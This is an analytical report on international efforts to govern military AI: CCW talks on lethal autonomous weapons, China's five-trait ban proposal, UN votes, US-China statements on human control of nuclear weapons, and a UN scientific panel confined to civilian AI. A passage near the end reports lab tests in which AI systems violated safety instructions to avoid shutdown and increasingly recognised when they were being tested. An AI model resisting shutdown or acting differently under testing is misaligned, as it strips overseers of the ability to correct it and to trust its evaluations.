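For more than a decade, diplomats in Geneva have held talks on one kind of military AI, lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty against weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, and they work under a strict consensus rule. The United States and China both belong to the treaty, and both call it the best forum for the subject. The talks are a useful test of an idea raised after the REAIM summits, which was to have an international process that covers military AI but gives every member a veto.

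### How the convention works

The convention sets general rules, and its five protocols cover particular weapons, such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Supporters of new law on LAWS want a sixth protocol. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

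In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to lead the work on LAWS, and it has met since 2017. Despite the name, any party can send a delegation. The Red Cross and campaign groups attend as observers. By 2019 the group had agreed on some principles, including that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that a state cannot pass responsibility for using them to a machine.

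From 2024 to 2026 the group's task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts could write down what an agreement might contain but could not say whether it would be legally binding. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on. The group spent thirty days in formal meetings on it over the three years.

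### China's papers of 2016, 2018 and 2021

China began with a fairly ambitious position. In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016), it supported a binding protocol on the use of LAWS, similar to the one on blinding lasers. It doubted that such weapons could tell soldiers from civilians and said they could not judge whether an attack was proportionate. It also warned that they would make wars cheaper and therefore more frequent. China argued that governments' existing legal reviews of their own new weapons could not solve the problem, because the reviews differ from state to state and bind nobody.

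The same paper made all this conditional on states first agreeing on a definition of LAWS. China rejected "human judgement" and "meaningful human control" as too vague for a definition, but many of the states and campaigners that want a treaty have built their proposals around meaningful human control.

In April 2018, China offered its own definition of autonomous weapons in a new paper. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, called the definition very narrow and noted that the paper dropped China's earlier support for a binding agreement. A few days later, the Chinese delegation nevertheless called for a ban. When campaigners asked what it meant, the delegation said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing or producing them, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental groups. Under such a ban,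 a state could build and stockpile the weapons, and other states would have to trust it not to use them in a war.

In December 2021 China widened the subject to military AI in general. China (2021) called for weapons to remain under human control and for efforts to ensure that people could suspend them at any time. It also proposed a "universal international regime" for military AI. China's arms control ambassador, Li Song, told the CCW's review conference that great powers in particular should show restraint, the South China Morning Post reported. In the same paper, China objected to "overstretching the notion of national security" and defended every country's right to technological progress. This was probably a complaint about American limits on technology sales to China.

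### The five-trait test of 2022

China's most precise proposal, the *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), would limit the discussion to weapons platforms that carry a lethal payload. A reconnaissance drone would be excluded, however autonomous, because it does not use its autonomy to kill.

China then divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has these traits:

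- It is lethal, with a sufficient payload and the means to deliver it.
- It is autonomous, with no human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task".
- Nobody can terminate its operation once it has started.
- It kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- It evolves, learning from its surroundings and expanding its abilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

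China describes the list as "include but not limited to", which implies that states could add to it. But the ban it suggests would apply only to weapons "with all of the five characteristics", so a weapon with four would not be banned. Adding a sixth required characteristic would narrow the ban further.

Under China's proposal, acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous if they are always under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and they comply with international humanitarian law. The proposal sets no common rules for these weapons. Countries would each decide on measures "based on their own national situation", and governments could exchange experience through workshops and case studies.

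Three hypothetical weapons show how the test works. The first is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over a battlefield until its software finds a tank and then dives into it. Its operator watches the flight and can call it off until the last few seconds. The second is a swarm of armed drones that flies into a marked area and attacks any vehicle on a list of military types. It has no radio link, so nobody can recall it. The third is an armed robot that guards the edge of a base without an operator and retrains its target-recognition software on whatever it meets. It has a remote off switch.

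| Trait | Loitering munition | Drone swarm | Learning robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control throughout | No | Yes | Yes |
| Impossible to stop | No | Yes | No |
| Indiscriminate | No | No | No |
| Evolves beyond expectation | No | No | Possibly |
| Banned under the 2022 proposal | No | No | No |

The loitering munition roughly fits China's description of an acceptable weapon, but the swarm is harder to classify. If its makers deleted the list of military vehicles, it would attack everything that moved, including ambulances. It would then have four of the traits of a banned weapon but escape the ban because its software does not learn. It would not be acceptable either, since nobody can suspend it. The paper does not explain what should happen to weapons that fit neither category.

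Because the robot has an off switch, the ban does not cover it, even if it has taught itself to fire at people its designers never intended as targets. A government could exempt almost any weapon by adding an off switch that nobody expects to use. The fifth trait, evolution, is also hard to apply because it depends on what people expected the weapon to learn. China seems to have recognised this, since it asked for more specific criteria on autonomy and evolution.

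The ban would cover only weapons that combine the worst features of the swarm and the robot. Few commanders would want a weapon that could attack their own troops and that nobody could stop. Even if somebody built one, the ban would add little, because international humanitarian law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons.

### The objection and China's reply

*Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), an article by Gerald Mako for the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, calls China's threshold for a ban "remarkably narrow". Mako argues that it excludes many autonomous weapons China is developing. Using some of these could still be unlawful, for example if they failed to recognise civilians in a crowded area. Responsibility would also be hard to assign, because China asks only for "appropriate" human involvement in weapons outside the ban.

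Most supporters of a treaty want a much wider ban. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024), they would prohibit weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and would require meaningful human control over all other autonomous weapons. This ban would probably cover the swarm, and the robot if it fired at people.

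China answered this objection in the 2022 paper. It argued that a weapon can be autonomous at some stages of an attack without being indiscriminate, so general prohibitions could "undermine the legitimate defense capabilities of countries". It also pointed out that much of the technology is dual-use. It argued that broader talks would lead to more disagreements and that a broad ban might interfere with peaceful uses.

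The argument about defence is a good reason not to ban all autonomy, but it doesn't justify allowing a weapon that nobody controls or can stop just because it doesn't learn. China's own description of acceptable weapons would exclude such a weapon. The dual-use argument is weaker against a weapons ban than against a limit on training AI models, because banning a type of armed drone leaves civilian research mostly unaffected.

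China's 2022 proposal of national measures for acceptable weapons is also hard to reconcile with its 2016 paper. In 2016 China argued that national weapons reviews were inadequate because they varied and had no binding force, and the measures it proposed in 2022 have the same two defects.

China has a precedent for a narrow ban. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers prohibits only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, and leaves armies free to use lasers for range-finding and guidance. A narrow ban may be the only kind that the CCW can adopt. But armies were developing blinding lasers at the time, whereas it is difficult to name a weapon with all five of the traits China lists.

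China's position has changed little since. In October 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", meaning after states agree on what the weapons are and how far the rules should reach. China's *Working paper* (2025), which the UN issued that November, spends more space on clearing landmines than on LAWS. It calls the CCW "the most appropriate forum" and asks for a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns, but does not repeat the five traits. Mako found no change in the test during the 2025 sessions. The meeting for which China wrote the paper lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

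### The American position

The United States has generally argued that existing law is enough. At the expert group's session in April 2018, it joined France, Israel, Russia and Britain in rejecting negotiations on new international law for these weapons. France has since changed its position, and in 2025 it was among 42 parties that said they were ready to negotiate an instrument.

International humanitarian law obliges attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm. Bruun and colleagues report that in the 2025 talks the United States accepted human judgment and control as useful guidance for meeting these duties, but denied that the law already requires such judgment and control. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross replied that the law requires both implicitly.

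If human control is a legal requirement, a weapon that operates without it is unlawful even if it never hits a civilian. In the American view, the army would have to answer only for how it used the weapon and whom the weapon struck. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for human judgment, but as national policy rather than a legal duty.

The American position has some advantages, because the existing rules already bind armies and apply to every new weapon without first needing a definition. But they are difficult to enforce when software makes the decision. Mako notes that China and the other major powers reveal little about the autonomous weapons they are building, so outsiders must mostly rely on each government's assessment of itself.

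The two governments are closer in the detailed negotiations than their public positions suggest. In 2025 both, along with Israel and Russia, insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons. Most states wanted to remove it, because a government might otherwise claim that a weapon meant to injure people or destroy equipment was not covered. The United States initially supported a compromise from the Red Cross that would keep the word but make clear that a weapon's non-lethal uses did not exempt it.

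China supports a ban in principle, while the United States would rather clarify existing law than write new law. But a ban limited to weapons with all five traits would leave both countries' arsenals largely unchanged.

### The votes in New York

Each year since 2023, Austria and other sponsors have also taken the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. States vote on the draft resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee in the autumn and then in the full Assembly. The resolutions on LAWS are not binding, and they leave the main work in Geneva. They are separate from the Assembly's resolutions on other military AI.

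The campaign Stop Killer Robots gives the committee totals in *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The full Assembly totals for 2023 and 2024 come from a forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, and the 2025 total comes from Bruun and colleagues.

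| Year | Committee: for, against, abstaining | Full Assembly: for | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152 | For | Abstained |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166 | For | Abstained |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164 | Against | Abstained |

Russia voted against all three resolutions. India voted against the 2023 resolution, according to Computer Weekly, and abstained in 2024. The 2025 resolution was milder than the 2024 one, which the United States had supported and which ordered two days of talks in New York. The 2025 text ordered no talks and called on the CCW's members to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Bruun and colleagues attribute the change in the US position partly to the new administration and partly to worse relations between states.

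China's abstentions are consistent with its papers. China says it eventually wants a binding instrument, so voting against the resolution would be awkward, but voting in favour would support negotiations before its conditions are met. In late 2026, 163 states supported the General Assembly resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The total alone does not show whether China or the United States had changed position.

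### The agreed text of September 2026

The expert group finished its work early on 5 September 2026. Nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that describes what LAWS are, according to an AFP report in Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In den Bosch called it "a monumental result". The non-binding text confirms that international humanitarian law applies and requires human judgment and control to ensure compliance with the law. It also includes measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life and to keep people accountable.

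The text was weaker than many states had hoped. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. France listed subjects that still needed work, including limits on a weapon's ability to change the parameters of its own mission. That ability is close to China's fifth trait and to the loss of control that an AI safety body would worry about.

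By then 76 states were willing to negotiate on the basis of the text before these last changes, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, more than half of all its parties. They could have started negotiations in a body that decided by majority vote.

The following week, governments met to prepare for the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. Review conferences take place every five years to decide what the treaty should do next. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), an automatic transcript of the opening session, records China as favouring "new rules to regulate new and emerging technologies". China hoped the conference would agree on a commonly acceptable plan of work. In the session on LAWS, which the United Nations also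 transcribed, China asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" reached by consensus. It did not propose a deadline, a binding protocol or the five-trait test.

The American delegation also praised the text, particularly its explanation of why control and human judgment are necessary for complying with the law. This position goes somewhat further than calling them useful guidance, but does not call them a legal requirement. For the next stage, the United States wanted more detailed work on how existing rules apply, over several years and with more meetings. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about their practice. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions".

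### What the Review Conference decided

The conference opened on 16 November 2026, but Russia held it up on the first day by objecting to the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia had complained in September that campaign groups were using their speaking time to make political accusations against states. Under the consensus rule, every party had to accept the arrangements before the conference could begin its work.

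Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates in a video message to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

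*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his judgments reflect that, but he describes the successive drafts in specific terms. The starting point was a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its main provisions were all in square brackets, meaning states had not agreed to them. One alternative would replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the wording of the expiring mandate.

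On Friday afternoon a new draft suggested a "framework protocol" that would mostly spell out existing law. Delegates seemed unsure what a framework protocol was. The proposal became a simple protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then the same instrument without that presumption. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft still called on states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both phrases had been removed by 3:30 a.m.

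States finally agreed on 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but they have not settled whether it will be legally binding. The new mandate is a small advance on the old one, which covered only the elements of an instrument. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Campaigners called the mandate watered-down.

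Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weaker agreement to opposition from both. The evidence against Russia is stronger, because Løvold ties Russia to particular words on the final night and is less specific about the United States. The outcome does suit the position Washington took in September, when it wanted time to clarify existing law and did not ask for new prohibitions.

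Neither Løvold nor the Associated Press lists China among the states that weakened the text. But the result was close to what China had asked for two months earlier, a mandate that everyone could accept and any party could still veto. China may not have needed to object, since Russia was doing so. China has said that a binding instrument should wait for agreement on definitions. In September the experts agreed on a description of LAWS, so China will need a different reason if it still considers conditions immature in 2028.

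### What the consensus rule achieved

Supporters of the CCW defend the veto on the grounds that it keeps the main military powers involved. India and South Korea both made this argument in September, and South Africa, though it wanted negotiations to begin, warned against moving the subject elsewhere. The September text partly supports this argument. States with very different armies agreed on a description of the weapons after failing to do so for years, and the United States accepted it despite having voted against the General Assembly's resolution.

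Because the Geneva talks work by consensus, they cannot go further than the most reluctant state allows. States could take the subject to the General Assembly, or negotiate a treaty outside the UN, as they did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those treaties ban the weapons, but the United States, China and Russia have not joined either. All three would probably also stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated in the same way.

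Like the Geneva talks, an AI safety body that covered armed forces and gave every member a veto might attract both China and the United States, then spend a decade describing the problem without agreeing on what to do about it. Advocates of a civilian-only mandate can reasonably cite Geneva as a reason to exclude military AI.

The comparison has limits, because the Geneva talks concern weapons that armies want. No army benefits from an AI system that it cannot stop or whose abilities grow beyond what its designers expected. China included both traits in its list, but only in combination with a lethal payload. An AI model in a defence ministry's data centre could have both without carrying a weapon, and the CCW would not cover it. Washington and Beijing might find it easier to agree on that danger than on drones. But outsiders could check for it only by examining how a military system learns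 and whether its operators can shut it down, and nobody in Geneva has persuaded either government to allow that for even one weapon.

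## The US-Chinese statement on human control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China agreed on a statement about military AI two years before the Geneva conference, without a similar negotiating process. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed that countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

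Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The presidents did not sign a joint document. Each government published its own account of the meeting, and Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints both. The American account mostly repeated the previous year's, and the Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* describes the nuclear sentence as its one notable development.

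A civilian-only safety body could not have covered human control of nuclear weapons, since only armed forces have them. The statement therefore matters to the dispute as evidence that the United States and China will sometimes accept a limit on military AI when the danger is catastrophic.

### The steps before Lima

The United States had held this position since at least 2022. In a joint paper for that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it promised with Britain and France to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to the warnings and advice behind it, although each government decides which actions are critical.

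The United States put nearly the same sentence into the February 2023 version of its Political Declaration, this time as a practice for every state. The final text of that November left it out, but US policy did not change. GZERO Media reported that in the summer of 2024 Tarun Chhabra, a technology official at the National Security Council, called human control a long-stated policy and wanted all countries to commit to it. Experts told GZERO that China had signalled at the UN that powerful weapons should stay under human control but had avoided saying so officially and directly about nuclear launches.

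The first official US-Chinese talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Biden and Xi had agreed to them in California the previous November, according to SecurityWeek. China's State Council said the two sides discussed the risks of AI and its global governance, and that China called for the UN to be the main channel for that governance. China-US Focus reported that the meeting produced no decisions, deliverables or joint statement. The talks probably did not cover nuclear decisions, according to VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*.

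That September, China declined to endorse the Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action, whose nuclear clause used the 2022 wording, including "informing and executing". About two months later, Xi accepted the shorter sentence in Lima. Nover, in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, called this a big victory for the outgoing Biden, but the wording Xi accepted was narrower than the Blueprint's.

### What the sentence leaves out

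A nuclear launch involves many steps besides the decision. Satellites and radars look for incoming missiles, software and analysts judge whether a signal is real, and officers brief the leader on the options. If the leader orders a strike, communication networks carry the order to the crews that fire the weapons. Specialists call these systems nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The Lima sentence covers the leader's decision but does not mention the other steps.

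Suppose an AI system in an early-warning centre mistakes a satellite launch for an attack, and a second system gives the president a ranked list of recommended retaliatory strikes. The president has a few minutes and approves the first option. Because a human made the decision, both governments could call this consistent with their Lima statement. Many experts, including former military officials, have warned that false or corrupted data could "poison" nuclear decision-making in this way and lead to a hasty launch, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

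The sentence also leaves "human control" undefined. It could mean that a leader must understand why the software raised the alarm, or only that a leader must press a button. A government could adopt a system that all but chooses the response and call it advice. This is the relabelling problem again, with "advice" as the useful label instead of "military".

The presidents also set up no way to verify the promise. An inspector would have to study launch procedures and warning software, which are among a nuclear power's most closely guarded secrets, and either side could change the software after the inspector left. The published sentence sets no date for further talks and no consequence for breaking the promise.

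### The General Assembly's wider demand

A year after Lima, other states tried to extend human control to all of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, its first attempt to address AI in NC3. According to the United Nations, the resolution demands "human control and oversight" of NC3 systems, including those that use AI, until all nuclear weapons are eliminated.

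The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among those against, and China, India and Pakistan among those abstaining, so none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favor.

The American, British and French votes are hard to reconcile with their 2022 pledge, which already covered actions that inform a nuclear decision. But the resolution went further by demanding oversight of entire systems and calling nuclear disarmament the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use. Nuclear powers that depend on deterrence usually resist such language. The Arms Control Association connects the American vote to the administration's general outlook on AI, which also led it to oppose the Assembly's separate resolution on military AI.

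China's abstention was milder and is consistent with accepting the principle but not every wording of it. RSIS still sees the resolution as a platform for multilateral talks on how humans control these systems. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) is more sceptical and lists rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as limits on what the resolution can do.

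### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The official AI dialogue lapsed after a single meeting, in Geneva. Unofficial talks continued, including a long-running series between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US-China dialogue* (2026) describes that series as sustained by mutual interest rather than trust.

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced a new official dialogue. Senate Foreign Relations Committee Democrats understood its purpose as discussing how to keep the most advanced AI models away from non-state actors. Both countries face this danger and neither army creates it, so the two governments could discuss it without revealing anything about their own forces. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended that the two sides exchange technical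 practices on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI, without arms-control-style negotiations. It also recommended including senior officials and technical experts in each delegation, citing how the 2024 meeting stalled.

During Xi's state visit to Washington that September, the two governments confirmed the dialogue, scheduled its next exchange for November and agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". None of the eight items concerns AI in nuclear command.

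The incident channel could still help with early warning, which the Lima sentence omitted. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in AI Safety in China's *China, US launch AI dialogue* warned that one side could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack, and a quick message might prevent that. Before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. But the White House fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, so it is unclear whether either government would have to report a failure in a military system. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

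The closest thing to a renewal came at the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Lawder and Chiacu reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave two versions of the agreement in a television interview the next day. In one, humans should "always be involved" in any military decision that AI makes. In the other, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first would cover both a drone choosing a target and a program ordering spare parts, while the second might cover neither.

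Both versions of the Shenzhen understanding go beyond nuclear weapons, so it is broader than the Lima statement. But it is weaker in one respect, because Bessent spoke of humans being involved, while the Lima statement required human control. Someone who watches an AI system work is in some sense involved but does not control it. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that at the same summit Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

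The trip produced a joint declaration in which Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, without a time frame. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is far smaller than those of the US and Russia (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). A promise that humans will decide on any launch avoids that objection because it does not affect how many warheads a country may have.

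| Text | What humans should control | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint paper, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Co-author | Not a party |
| Political Declaration, February 2023 | The same | Author | Not a party |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | No nuclear clause | Author | Did not endorse |
| Seoul Blueprint, September 2024 | The same as in 2022 | Endorsed | Declined |
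| Lima statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreed | Agreed |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Against | Abstained |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Major military actions (human "involvement" only) | Agreed, according to Bessent | Agreed, according to Bessent |

### A model or an exception

The statement offers some encouragement to those who want a safety body to cover military AI. Two rivals accepted a limit on their own armed forces because both feared the same disaster, and two American administrations with very different views of AI regulation each reached an understanding with Xi. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports that Robin Geiss, the director of UNIDIR, said at the end of June 2026 that countries broadly agreed on keeping AI out of nuclear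 command and control. That summary is generous, because their positions allow AI to do a good deal short of the launch decision.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, also point to a precedent for regular contact between the two militaries, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which they discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren conclude that such mechanisms last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful to some degree. An AI safety body might therefore do better to address one military danger at a time than to cover military AI as a whole.

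On a sceptical reading, the two governments could agree only because the statement was bilateral, brief and impossible to check. The evidence is strongest for brevity. China refused the longer clause in Seoul, accepted the shorter one in Lima, and abstained on a still longer text in the UN General Assembly.

The United States did not need a bilateral format under Biden, when it endorsed the Seoul clause alongside 60 other states. Under Trump it has opposed UN texts while making deals directly with Beijing, and Kratsios's warning suggests that it would object to handing the subject to an international body. For China, both the format and the wording changed between Seoul and Lima, so it is impossible to say which one mattered.

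Nobody has offered either government a version that outsiders could check, so it is unknown whether they would accept one. The sceptics are probably right, though. Neither country has accepted outside checks on any other kind of military AI, and nuclear command would be an odd place to start. The sentence was also easy to agree to, since few leaders would want to give up the power to decide on a nuclear war. Because both governments already intended to keep that power, their agreement is little evidence that they would accept limits on things they want to do.

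An advocate of a civilian-only mandate could also cite the statement to argue that the two powers can handle the worst military dangers between themselves while the international body deals with companies. Under that division, nothing would currently cover AI used in early warning or in advice to commanders except an incident channel whose scope is undefined.

Geiss proposes a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define, and thinks the United States and China should discuss it. A safety body and the two governments could share this work. The body could help define the thresholds from published research without entering a military site. For example, it could propose a false-alarm rate above which nobody should rely on a warning system in a crisis. Washington and Beijing would then have to decide whether to observe the thresholds, and each would still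 have to trust the other's assurance that it was complying.

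## Bodies already limited to civilian AI

Three international bodies already leave military AI to governments, because their founding texts limit them to civilian AI. In August 2025, one UN resolution created both the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which reviews research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to every member state. Less than a year later, China founded the third, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). These bodies are a fair test of whether the limit makes the United States and China more willing to take part, but not of a civilian-only inspectorate, because none of them can inspect or punish anyone.

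### How the UN's limit hardened

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations in New York, which began in January 2025 and produced resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It gives the panel 40 members, no more than two from any country, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They review existing research and publish a yearly report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and covers subjects such as safety, human rights and gaps in countries' capacity.

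The limit to civilian AI became stricter from one draft to the next. The second revision of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which states decided to create the two bodies. That draft did not restrict what the panel could study.

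| Text | Non-military limit | What states would prepare for a review in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Second revision | Applies to the 2024 compact | A chapter on AI governance |
| Third revision, June 2025 | The resolution "focuses on" non-military AI | A separate resolution on AI governance |
| Fourth revision | The resolution and both bodies' activities are "limited to" the non-military domain | A negotiated declaration |
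| Final text, August 2025 | Same as the fourth revision | Common understandings, reached through consultations |

In the third revision of the UN General Assembly draft, the resolution "focuses on" civilian AI, so the panel could have argued that a military example was relevant to a civilian risk. The fourth revision ruled this out by applying the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", which "do not refer to" AI for military purposes. Read literally, this bars the panel from even mentioning military AI. Over the same weeks, governments first expanded and then cut back the plans for the 2027 review, so they were weakening what the process would produce while tightening the exclusion.

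The drafts do not show which government wanted the change. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, which compared the June text with the previous one, reported the new limit without naming a sponsor. The Trump administration did not invent the idea, since the compact had already been confined to civilian matters in September 2024, when Joe Biden was president. The stricter wording, however, dates from the Trump administration's first year in office. Any government with an advanced military programme, including Beijing and Washington, had a motive to ask for the limit.

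The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The United States could have insisted on one. It was evidently willing to stand alone, since at the same meeting it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

That tolerance did not last. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in early 2026, the American representative asked for a recorded vote and, citing sovereignty, registered a "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted", the United Nations reported. Washington objected even though the panel could not study American forces and two of its 40 members were American.

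### What the panel could say

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, published its preliminary report in July 2026. The panel explains that it does not address military AI or lethal autonomous weapons because resolution 79/325 "explicitly limits" its activities (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The limit appears in the resolution's preamble, which normally guides interpretation rather than creating obligations, but the panel treated it as binding.

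The panel also read this limit more broadly than its wording required, concluding that chemical and biological misuse falls outside its mandate "to the extent that" it concerns the military domain. That leaves misuse by non-state actors, where the panel found that AI is gradually reducing the expertise needed to develop and use engineered biological agents, but that scientists still poorly understand the extent of the danger. The panel will not assess a government's own biological weapons programme, even though such a programme might use the same model and techniques with far more money and better laboratories.

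The panel covered cyberattack much more fully. It described how Anthropic's Mythos and similar models found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers within weeks. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed data packets. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. On CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known flaws in real software, the best score rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in about a year.

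The panel acknowledged that the same skill serves attackers and defenders, but the attackers it described were mainly criminals and "novice private actors". The best-funded potential users of such a model also include military and intelligence services. The panel's findings are easy to apply to them, because a flaw in OpenBSD is as useful to a cyber command as to a thief. The report is therefore a good guide to what the technology can do in cyberspace, but it gives a poor picture of who is likely to use it.

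The exclusion limited the panel least on loss of control. The panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that AI systems in laboratory tests have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. It also found that leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes the tests less trustworthy. These findings don't depend on who owns the system, so the panel could report them without discussing military AI. It could not assess what such behaviour would mean in a system that selects targets or warns of a missile attack.

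### What the Dialogue left alone

Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It had more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, identified converging views: AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation.

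None of the four concerns weapons, cyberattack or loss of control. The mandate explains why weapons are absent, but not the other two. The panel had just warned governments about both, and resolution 79/325 did not prevent them from discussing the warning. Most of the countries attending do not build advanced AI, and many cared more about getting access to it, as a representative of the Catholic peace movement observed in Pax Christi International's *Governing AI in Geneva*. A safety body with universal membership would face the same pressure to focus on development, whether or not its mandate covered military AI.

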